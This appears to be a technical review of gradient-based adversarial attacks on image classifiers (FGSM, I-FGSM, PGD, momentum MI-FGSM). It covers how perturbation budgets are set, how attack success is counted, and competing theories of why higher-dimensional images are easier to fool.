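# Perturbation budgets and momentum in gradient-based attacks on image classifiers

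## The attacks, the budget and how success is counted

A gradient-based attack slightly changes an image's pixels, in a direction computed from a classifier's gradients, to get the image misclassified. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation. Researchers run these attacks largely to find out how easily a model can be fooled. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how far the attack may change the image. It stands in for whether a person would still see the same picture, which is much harder to express as a formula.

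### The loss, the gradient and the nearest wrong image

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each of its classes. Its loss on an image measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for an image x with label y is

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the value of each colour channel in each pixel increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these rates in one backward pass through the network.

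The research began with a search for the nearest misclassified image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked a wrong label l and looked for the smallest perturbation r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier, m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value within the valid range. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. They found a barely visible perturbation for every image they tried. The perturbations also fooled other models. When training images were perturbed to fool one small network for handwritten digits, a second network misclassified 20.3% of them, though it had classified all the originals correctly. Larger random noise caused the second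 network no errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the problem round. They fixed the size of the perturbation in advance and asked how far the loss could rise within it:

maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the form that most later attacks share, and it is where the budget enters.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

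The two problems above use different norms, which measure the size of a whole perturbation as one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one value by 16 and changing every value by 16 give the same L∞ norm, but the L2 norms are 16 and 16√N, where N is the number of values in the image. An L∞ budget therefore limits how far each value may move, but not how many values may move that far. In this report, ε is an L∞ budget unless another norm is named.

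Budgets also come in different units. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 before passing the image to the classifier, so the same budget can appear as 16, 16/255 or 0.063. Likewise, 8/255 is about 0.031, and a single grey level is about 0.004. Some models use other input scales. In the best-known picture in the field, Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, which was one grey level because GoogLeNet's input scale is wider than 0 to 1.

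### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The reasoning treats the loss as linear near x. Each pixel then changes the loss by its gradient times its own change, independently of the rest, so the loss rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises it. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient.

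The loss of a real network curves, and the direction that was best at x may be poor further out. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each. This is iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), or the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))}

The clipping does two jobs. It pulls each value back to within ε of the original, and it keeps each value between 0 and 255:

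Clip{x′} = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1. At ε = 16 they took 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its budget. They kept ε at or below 16 in their later experiments because they judged that people would see such perturbations only as slight noise, if they noticed them at all. Another common choice is α = ε/T for T steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that this makes clipping to the budget unnecessary, since T steps of that length cannot add up to more than ε. The image must still be clipped to the valid pixel range.

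Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, starts from a random point inside the budget:

x₀ = x + random noise within ±ε, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π returns the image to the nearest point within the budget, which for an L∞ budget is the same as clipping. The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is a little misleading, because I-FGSM also projects. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) remark in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the two attacks differ only in their starting point. PGD's random start let Mądry and colleagues rerun the attack up to 100,000 times on one image. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, which they took as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients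 alone would not find perturbations with much higher loss.

If a pixel has the value 245 and the budget is 16, an attack can change it to any value from 229 to 255. The budget alone would allow values up to 261, but pixel values only range from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Direction of each step | Value of the pixel | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 16 | up | 261, clipped to 255 | +10 |
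| FGSM, one step of 16 | down | 229 | −16 |
| I-FGSM, four steps of 4 | down, down, up, down | 241, 237, 241, 237 | −8 |
| PGD from a random start at 251, seven steps of 4 | down every time | 247, 243, 239, 235, 231, then 229 twice after clipping | −16 |

In the I-FGSM row, one reversal in four steps meant that the pixel changed by only half its budget. Momentum adds past gradients to the current one, which makes such reversals rarer, so the attack uses more of the budget.

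### Aims, access and defence

All the formulas so far describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label and subtracts the sign of the loss gradient for that label, whereas an untargeted attack adds the sign of the gradient for the true label. The distinction matters more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, for example, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues found such mistakes uninteresting, so in 2016 they designed a variant that targets the class the model rates least likely.

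A white-box attack is computed on the model it is meant to fool. A transfer attack is computed on one model, the surrogate, and used against another, the target, whose gradients are unavailable. "Black-box" is a looser term. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting where the attacker can observe the target's outputs, whereas a transfer attack needs no contact with the target. Transfer attacks are much less certain to succeed than white-box attacks. The competition report by Kurakin and colleagues puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

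Adversarial training is the main defence in the studies discussed here, and it consists of training a model on attacked images so that it resists attacks within a chosen budget. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem with two layers,

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ is the network's weights and δ the perturbation. The attack solves the inner part and training solves the outer part.

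### The datasets

Five image collections recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals, colour | Varies; often resized to 224 × 224 or 299 × 299 | 150,528 or 268,203 | 1,000 |
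| ImageNet-compatible set | 1,000 photographs, colour | 299 × 299 | 268,203 | ImageNet's 1,000 |

The same budget per value allows a larger L2 perturbation on an image with more values. If every value moves by 16/255, the L2 size of the perturbation is about 1.8 on MNIST, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on a 299 × 299 colour image. Image content also affects the choice of budget. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST pixels as essentially binary, "ink" or "no ink", which is one reason experimenters allow budgets on MNIST, such as 0.3 (about 77 grey levels), that would badly degrade a photograph.

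The ImageNet-compatible set comes from a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. The organisers wanted images that no competitor had trained on, so they collected new ones, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring. The development images have become a standard test set for transfer attacks. They are easy to confuse with the 1,000 images that Dong and colleagues drew from ImageNet's validation set, but the two sets differ in a way that affects the scores.

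### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. Clean error is the share of unaltered images that it misclassifies, and studies differ on whether to remove this error from the success rate.

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three in use. An altered image may count because the model's prediction has changed, because the prediction is wrong for the altered image, or because the prediction differs from the original image's true label. The three definitions are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small, but they differ for an inaccurate classifier, because an image it already misclassified meets the third definition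 without any attack.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and tries them on two targets. Before the attack, target A misclassifies 200 of them and target B misclassifies 20. The attack then breaks exactly one in ten of the images that each target had right: 80 for A and 98 for B. Counted over all the images, the success rate is 28% against A and 11.8% against B, although the attack worked equally well on both. An "attack" that changed nothing would score 20% against A. In general, if e is the clean error and s the success rate among correctly classified images, then

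success rate over all images = e + (1 − e) · s

provided that the images the model had wrong stay wrong.

Published figures show the same effect. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model that reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 85.6% on FGSM images transferred from a normally trained copy of the network. The attack's success rate over all images was therefore 14.4%, but 12.7 points of that is the model's error rate on unaltered images. The attack caused errors on only about 2% of the images that the model had classified correctly. In an even starker case from the 2013 paper, a linear classifier misclassified 21.2% of its training images unaltered and 21.1% after an attack transferred from another network. A reader who saw only the second number would think that the attack had worked on a fifth of the images.

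One remedy is to test only on images that every model classifies correctly. Dong and colleagues did this with their seven models because they thought success rates "less meaningful" otherwise. This removes clean error completely, but the test set then contains only images that are easy for every model. Another remedy is to change the denominator. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) explains that accuracy under attack depends as much on the model's clean accuracy as on how well it resists the attack, and that the success rate and accuracy under attack add up to 100% only when clean accuracy is perfect.

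Work on the 1,000-image ImageNet-compatible set often does neither. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) both calculate the success rate over all the adversarial images created. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating attacks with human viewers, rejects the set partly because images that the target model already misclassifies count as successes. It also objects that some of the images have watermarks or look edited before any attack.

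Few successes against an accurate modern classifier probably come from images it already misclassified, because a classifier supplied the labels. Adversarially trained targets may have more of these errors, as they tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. In tests by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM scored 39.7% against such a target and the momentum version scored 40.6%. Against a target defended by a denoising filter, the same attacks scored 5.9% and 17.9%. The small gain from momentum against the adversarially trained target suggests that its rate of about 40% is mostly clean error, meaning mistakes on unaltered images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) misclassified 39.4% of unaltered images. If the target used by Wang and colleagues has a similar error rate, the attacks caused almost none of the errors counted as successes.

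## What theory predicts a given budget can achieve

If a classifier behaves like a linear function near an image, a short calculation gives the largest effect an attack can have within a given budget, and therefore the smallest budget that changes the label. Both depend on how many pixel values the image has. Researchers disagree about whether this makes large images inherently easier to attack, or whether they are easier to attack only with current networks.

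### The best move under an L∞ limit

A classifier computes a score for each class, known as a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin M(x) is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the prediction is right as long as M is positive. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the N pixel values. If the margin is linear near x, a perturbation δ changes it by

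M(x + δ) − M(x) = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N

As in the reasoning behind FGSM, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The lowest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is −ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by setting δᵢ = −ε · sign(gᵢ). The largest possible fall in the margin is therefore

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute gradients. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss instead of the margin. With two classes this makes no difference, because the loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), which rises whenever M falls. With more classes, the loss gradient blends the scores of all the wrong classes, and some of its signs may differ from those of the margin.

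The sign step is the best move only under an L∞ limit. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 0.1. The sign step changes the output by 0.042 and has an L2 size of 0.173. A step of the same L2 size along the gradient changes the output by 0.055, but it moves the first pixel by 0.164, which is over the budget. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to a first approximation, an L∞ attack raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient, and an L2 attack raises it by the L2 budget times the gradient's L2 norm.

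For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of them after a sign step of 0.25.

### Random noise of the same size

Suppose instead that each pixel moves up or down by ε at random. This noise has the same L∞ and L2 sizes as the sign step, but its effects on the margin mostly cancel. The change in the margin has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖g‖₂. If every entry of g has the same magnitude m, the sign step changes the margin by εmN, while the noise typically changes it by εm√N. The sign step's effect is then √N times as large, which is 28 times for an MNIST image, 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

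The same cancellation makes random noise a poor substitute for attacked images in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random noise of ±ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

The factor of √N also holds for some nonlinear classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared random and adversarial perturbations of linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the comparison to classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes, is curved. They proved that if the boundary is flat enough, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √N times as long, in the L2 norm, as the shortest one that reaches the boundary.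 For an attacker who can choose the best perturbation only within a random k-dimensional subspace, the factor is about √(N/k), which is ten when k is 1% of N. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) also covers noise drawn from an L∞ budget, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

### The budget needed to change the label

An attack succeeds when the fall in the margin is at least as large as the margin itself. Under the linear assumption, this requires

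ε ≥ M(x) / ‖g‖₁

Since ‖g‖₁ is N times the mean absolute gradient, a larger image needs a smaller ε if the margin and that mean stay the same. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 5 and a mean absolute gradient of 0.05, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. With 784 inputs, ‖g‖₁ is 39.2, so the required ε is 5/39.2, or about 0.128. With 150,528 inputs, the required ε is about 0.0007, which is less than a fifth of a grey level and too small for an 8-bit image to store.

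A constant mean gradient is a strong assumption, however, because networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights on each input. If the mean gradient instead shrinks as 1/√N, the required budget falls much more slowly as N grows. A mean gradient of 0.05 at 784 inputs would then be about 0.025 at 3,072 inputs and 0.0036 at 150,528.

| Inputs (N) | Required ε, constant gradient | Required ε, gradient shrinking with √N | L2 size of a full budget of 8/255 |
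|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.128 (33 grey levels) | 0.128 (33 grey levels) | 0.88 |
| 3,072 | 0.033 (8 grey levels) | 0.064 (16 grey levels) | 1.74 |
| 150,528 | 0.0007 (0.2 grey levels) | 0.009 (2.3 grey levels) | 12.2 |

If the mean gradient were inversely proportional to N, the required ε would be 0.128 at every size. The dispute over input dimension is largely about which of these cases describes real networks.

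The last column of the table is ε√N, the L2 size of the perturbation when all N values move by the full ε. Clipping and reversed steps make the actual size smaller.

Conversely, dividing an L2 size by √N gives the root-mean-square change per value. An L2 perturbation of size 1 comes to about 9 grey levels per value on an MNIST image, but only 0.7 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A fixed L2 budget therefore allows less change per value as images grow, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues increase the budget with √N when they compare image sizes.

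### The case that classifiers are to blame

The 2023 survey *It Is All About Data* separates work that attributes the effect of dimension to the geometry of high-dimensional data from work that attributes it to particular kinds of classifier. The original argument by Goodfellow and colleagues belongs to the second group. They noted that the sign step changes a linear model's output by εmN, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs, N, while ε stays fixed.

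Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score and the change in the score both increase with N, so their ratio stays the same. In terms of the condition above, the margin grows along with ‖g‖₁. They tested this with support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, on images of 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 and 200 × 200 pixels. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took perturbations with L2 sizes of 4.6 and 31, respectively. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the larger images have 51 times as many pixels.

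They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and give equal weight to every pixel on the right, so an attacker had to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary. That is a change of 0.5 per pixel at any resolution, and a person would also see the result as halfway between the classes. Linearity and high dimension therefore don't make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations unless its weights are also spread over pixels that carry little information about the class.

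Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued that neural networks begin training with weights of roughly this kind. The usual initialization gives each weight a random value with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its neuron, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The typical weight on each of N inputs then has a size of about 1/√N, so the sum of the absolute gradients grows as N × 1/√N = √N, which is the second case in the table. For the required ε to stay constant as images grow, the typical weight would have to be about 1/N.

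The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It assumes independent random weights, so it applies only before training. It does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, which have connections that skip layers.

To test whether the effect survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters at each size. The L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew with √N, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. They found a similar dependence on size in a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs that they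 shrank from 256 × 256.

The enlarged images contain no more information than the originals. A network could average each block of copied pixels and be exactly as hard to fool as before, so the extra vulnerability in this experiment must come from how the networks learn.

### The case that the images are to blame

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for limits that apply to every possible classifier. They treated images as points in a cube with N dimensions, one for each pixel value. They assumed that each class has a bounded probability density, and that the classifier gives a label to every point in the cube. Their theorem concerns any class c whose label covers at most half of the cube. With the exponent as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it, the theorem gives the following lower bound on the probability that the classifier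 gets a random image from class c wrong, either unaltered or after a perturbation of L2 size at most ε:

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over the whole cube, and it rises as they gather in a smaller region. The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, almost every point in a cube lies close to any set that fills at least half of it.

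For an evenly spread class, an L2 perturbation of size 1 is enough to fool any classifier on more than 99% of images. The same L2 size means a smaller change per pixel on a larger image, so the change needed per pixel shrinks as dimension grows. Real images are far from evenly spread, and U can grow fast enough with dimension to cancel this effect. For example, if a class keeps each pixel within half of its range, it fills a fraction 2^(−N) of the cube, and U is 2^N. The theorem then guarantees nothing until the root-mean-square change per pixel reaches about 0.47, whether the image has 784 values or 150,528.

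The theorem is even weaker for the L∞ budgets that most attacks use. The same formula applies, but ε is now the largest change to any pixel and cannot usefully exceed 1. At 8/255 the bound is negative even for an evenly spread class, so it gives no information. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly attain the limit, so a better proof could not improve it much.

The researchers also experimented with MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width exactly doubles the L2 perturbation needed to fool every classifier. Since √N also doubles, the change per pixel stays the same. Networks with ordinary training were much easier to fool on the larger images, but the perturbation needed to fool adversarially trained networks closely followed the predicted doubling. The researchers attributed the extra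 vulnerability to weak training, and results from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also suggest this cause.

The two groups differ over what explains the gap between datasets. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST, enlarged to 3,136 values per image, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image and the same number of classes. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U. The comparison rules out the number of inputs as the cause of this gap, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation, because they did not measure U and the datasets also differ in other ways, including the distances between their classes.

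### Later replies

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, published in 2019, raises an objection to geometric arguments of this type. Natural images may not lie near the edge of a region, even if most points in the region do. If they all lie near the centre, the argument does not explain why attacks on them succeed.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, although the proof gives no general method for finding it. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as a reason to think that natural images meet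 the first condition.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked this requirement on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated images. For each class, they estimated the volume of the smallest box that held all the images and was aligned with their main directions of variation. For the seed photographs, the average side of the box fell from about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 × 96. These figures are rough because there were too few original images for the calculation, so they added altered copies to each class. But the conclusion has a wide margin for error, because with boxes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing until the root-mean-square change per pixel exceeds about 0.5 at 32 × 32 and 0.96 at 96 × 96.

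The images nevertheless became easier to attack as resolution rose. The team trained 192 networks on images shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels per side, and measured the mean squared change needed for 90% success. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell more than twentyfold on the AI-generated images and about sixfold on the food photographs, where the root-mean-square change went from about 4.5 grey levels to 1.9. If the required change per pixel fell with √N, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' analysis predicts for untrained networks, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. Networks without any defence came closer to this on the food photographs, where it fell between 6.5-fold and 28-fold. The direction agrees with the theory, but the rate varies too much between networks for √N to be a law. These tests used L2 perturbations, so they do not directly give the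 required L∞ budgets.

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, a 2019 study of resized MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, robustness generally declined as images grew, but very small images were also less robust against most of the attacks.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports an apparent exception at a fixed L∞ budget. Under an attack with ε = 4/255, a network adversarially trained on 224 × 224 images classified 56.1% of images correctly at that resolution and 57.3% at 256 × 256. Most of this gain came from accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 75.9% to 76.9%. The attack's success rate on images the network had classified correctly before the attack hardly changed, at about 26% and 25%. At ε = 8/255, the success rate rose from 60% at 224 pixels to 64% at 320. Higher resolution thus helps both the classifier and the attacker, and the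 attacker's advantage shows mainly at larger budgets.

The evidence favours Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary networks become more vulnerable as images get larger. Shafahi and colleagues are right that the number of inputs alone does not set the limit for all classifiers, but their theorem is too weak to show where the limit lies for real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the remaining effect comes from the data and how much from the networks.

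### Where the linear account stops holding

The margin condition uses the gradient at the original image, so it is reliable only while the gradient stays roughly the same under perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient size closely predicted vulnerability on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 grey levels. Their tests of image size used a budget of 0.08%, or about 0.2 grey levels. The common budgets of 8 and 16 grey levels are about 6 and 13 times the 1.3-level budget, so the close match does not show that the linear calculation works at those larger budgets.

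Networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear, and an attack may cross many linear pieces before it reaches the edge of the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues followed one MNIST image along the sign direction and found that each class's score changed in a few long straight stretches. This supports the linear account over a wider range, at least for that image and network. Under the curvature condition of Fawzi and colleagues, the boundary curvature permitted for a random direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the input dimension. Their estimates still matched the behaviour of the deep networks they tested, which suggests that the boundaries near ordinary images are quite flat.

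If the loss were linear, a larger budget could never make a sign step less effective, but FGSM's success rate sometimes declines at large budgets. The valid pixel range also limits the attack. A black pixel cannot get darker, so its gradient contributes nothing when the sign step would darken it. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so the attack may lose a large part of ε‖g‖₁ and need a larger budget.

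The condition also assumes that the attacker knows the target's gradient. In a transfer attack the signs come from a surrogate, and every pixel where the two models' signs disagree moves the target's margin the wrong way. If all the gradients have the same magnitude and a share p of the signs agree, the margin falls by only

(2p − 1) · ε‖g‖₁

At 60% agreement with the target's gradient, the attack has a fifth of its white-box effect, so it needs five times the budget. For the hypothetical classifier with 150,528 inputs and shrinking gradients, the required ε rises from 2.3 grey levels to about 12. An iterative transfer attack can therefore improve within the same budget by taking steps that agree better with the target's gradient or by moving more of the pixels all the way to the limit.

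## How momentum changes an iterative attack

With momentum, each step of an optimisation follows a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Boris Polyak introduced the idea in 1964, and it is now standard in training neural networks. Dong and colleagues added it to I-FGSM so that the altered images would fool unseen models more often.

### MI-FGSM line by line

Momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM) starts from the original image with the running sum at zero, g₀ = 0. It then repeats two updates T times:

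gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), with α = ε/T

In the first line, the attacker computes the loss gradient at the current image, as in I-FGSM, and divides it by its L1 norm so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. The attacker then multiplies the running sum by the decay factor μ and adds the normalised gradient. In the second line, the attacker moves each pixel by α in the direction of the sign of the new sum.

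I-FGSM doesn't need the normalisation because taking the sign removes the gradient's scale, but scale matters in a running sum. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the attack pushes p from 0.99 to 0.01, that factor grows from 0.01 to 0.99. Without normalisation, the late gradients would count about 99 times as much as the first one, other things being equal, and the early steps would hardly affect the sum. Dong and colleagues remark that any other norm would also work.

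The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients carry. A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ, so after nine steps it keeps 0.2% of its weight at μ = 0.5 and 39% at μ = 0.9. At μ = 0, only the latest gradient counts and the attack becomes I-FGSM. At μ = 1, the usual setting, all gradients count equally. When μ is above 1, older gradients outweigh newer ones. If μ is very large, every step follows the signs of the first gradient, and T steps of ε/T add up to a single FGSM step. MI-FGSM therefore ranges from I-FGSM at μ = 0 to FGSM at very large μ.

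### A two-pixel example

An example image has two pixel values, A and B. The budget is ε = 16 and each attack takes T = 10 steps, so the step size is α = 1.6. The normalised gradient alternates between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.2). Pixel A's gradient is always positive, so both attacks raise A by 1.6 at every step, for a total change of +16. The attacks change pixel B differently because its gradient alternates between +0.6 and −0.2.

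| Step | B's normalised gradient | I-FGSM: total change in B | B's running sum at μ = 1 | MI-FGSM: total change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | 0.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | +3.2 |
| 3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | 1.0 | +4.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | +6.4 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 9 | +0.6 | +1.6 | 2.2 | +14.4 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | +16 |

I-FGSM leaves B where it started, while MI-FGSM moves it by the full budget. The perturbation's L∞ norm is 16 in both cases, but its L2 norm is 16 with I-FGSM and √(16² + 16²), or about 22.6, with MI-FGSM.

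B's upward gradients are three times as large as its downward ones, so on balance the loss rises as B increases. I-FGSM does not account for this because it takes steps of the same length in both directions. The running sum restores the information about gradient size that the sign function discards.

How much momentum this takes depends on the pixel. After the second step, B's running sum is 0.6μ − 0.2, which is positive only if μ is greater than 1/3. Below that value B reverses at every step and ends at zero, and above it B moves up at all ten steps. In general, a pixel whose gradient alternates between +a and a smaller −b keeps its direction if μ exceeds b/a. This ratio varies across the pixels of a real image, so raising μ towards 1 brings more of them to the edge of the budget. Unlike in this example, two real attacks also have different gradients once they have moved to different images.

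### Why the altered images might transfer better

In tests by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM fooled unseen models about twice as often as I-FGSM at the same budget. They offer three explanations: momentum steadies the direction of the steps, helps the attack escape poor local maxima of the loss, and makes the perturbation larger in the L2 norm.

To test whether momentum makes the direction of the steps steadier, they attacked an Inception-v3 network on 1,000 images and measured the cosine similarity of successive steps, which is 1 for steps in the same direction and 0 for steps at right angles. The similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. For sign steps, it equals 1 minus twice the share of pixels that reverse. In the two-pixel example, it is 0 for I-FGSM, where one of the two pixels reverses at each step, and 1 for MI-FGSM, where neither does.

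Two networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but one may misclassify small pockets around an image that the other classifies correctly. I-FGSM can climb into such a pocket on the surrogate, a poor maximum, and stay there, producing an adversarial example that fails on the target. Momentum may carry the attack past the pocket. Dong and colleagues compare this problem to overfitting, with the image corresponding to the weights in training and the surrogate to the training data.

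A "poor" maximum in this sense may still have a high loss. Mądry and colleagues found that many restarts of PGD ended at very similar losses, and both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM fool the surrogate nearly every time. If "poor" only means that the maximum transfers badly, the explanation restates the result and needs support from a separate measurement, such as how fast the surrogate's loss falls when the altered image shifts slightly.

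Steadier directions and larger size are hard to separate because one produces the other. If every pair of steps has the same cosine similarity c, and no pixel hits a limit, the L2 size after T steps is

ε√N · √((1 + (T − 1)c) / T)

With ten steps, this is 32% of the largest possible size when c = 0, 74% when c = 0.5 and 100% when c = 1. The higher cosine similarity for MI-FGSM therefore fits both explanations equally well.

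Perturbation size alone cannot explain why MI-FGSM transfers more often than FGSM. FGSM's single step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, so no attack within the same L∞ budget can produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, apart from the effect of the valid pixel range. Yet in tests by Dong and colleagues, attacks computed on Inception-v3 succeeded against Inception-v4 28.2% of the time with FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM must also produce better signs than FGSM, which takes its signs from the gradient at the original image.

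That leaves open how much perturbation size contributes to the advantage over I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues also ran versions of the attacks with an L2 budget, and momentum still helped. When they attacked a group of six models, it raised the success rate against a seventh, Inception-v3, from 65.3% to 89.7%. But the budget only sets an upper limit, so the perturbations may still have differed in size. Each step has length ε/T, so an attack whose steps keep changing direction ends well short of ε. Ten steps at right angles to each other would produce a perturbation only 32% as long as the budget allows.

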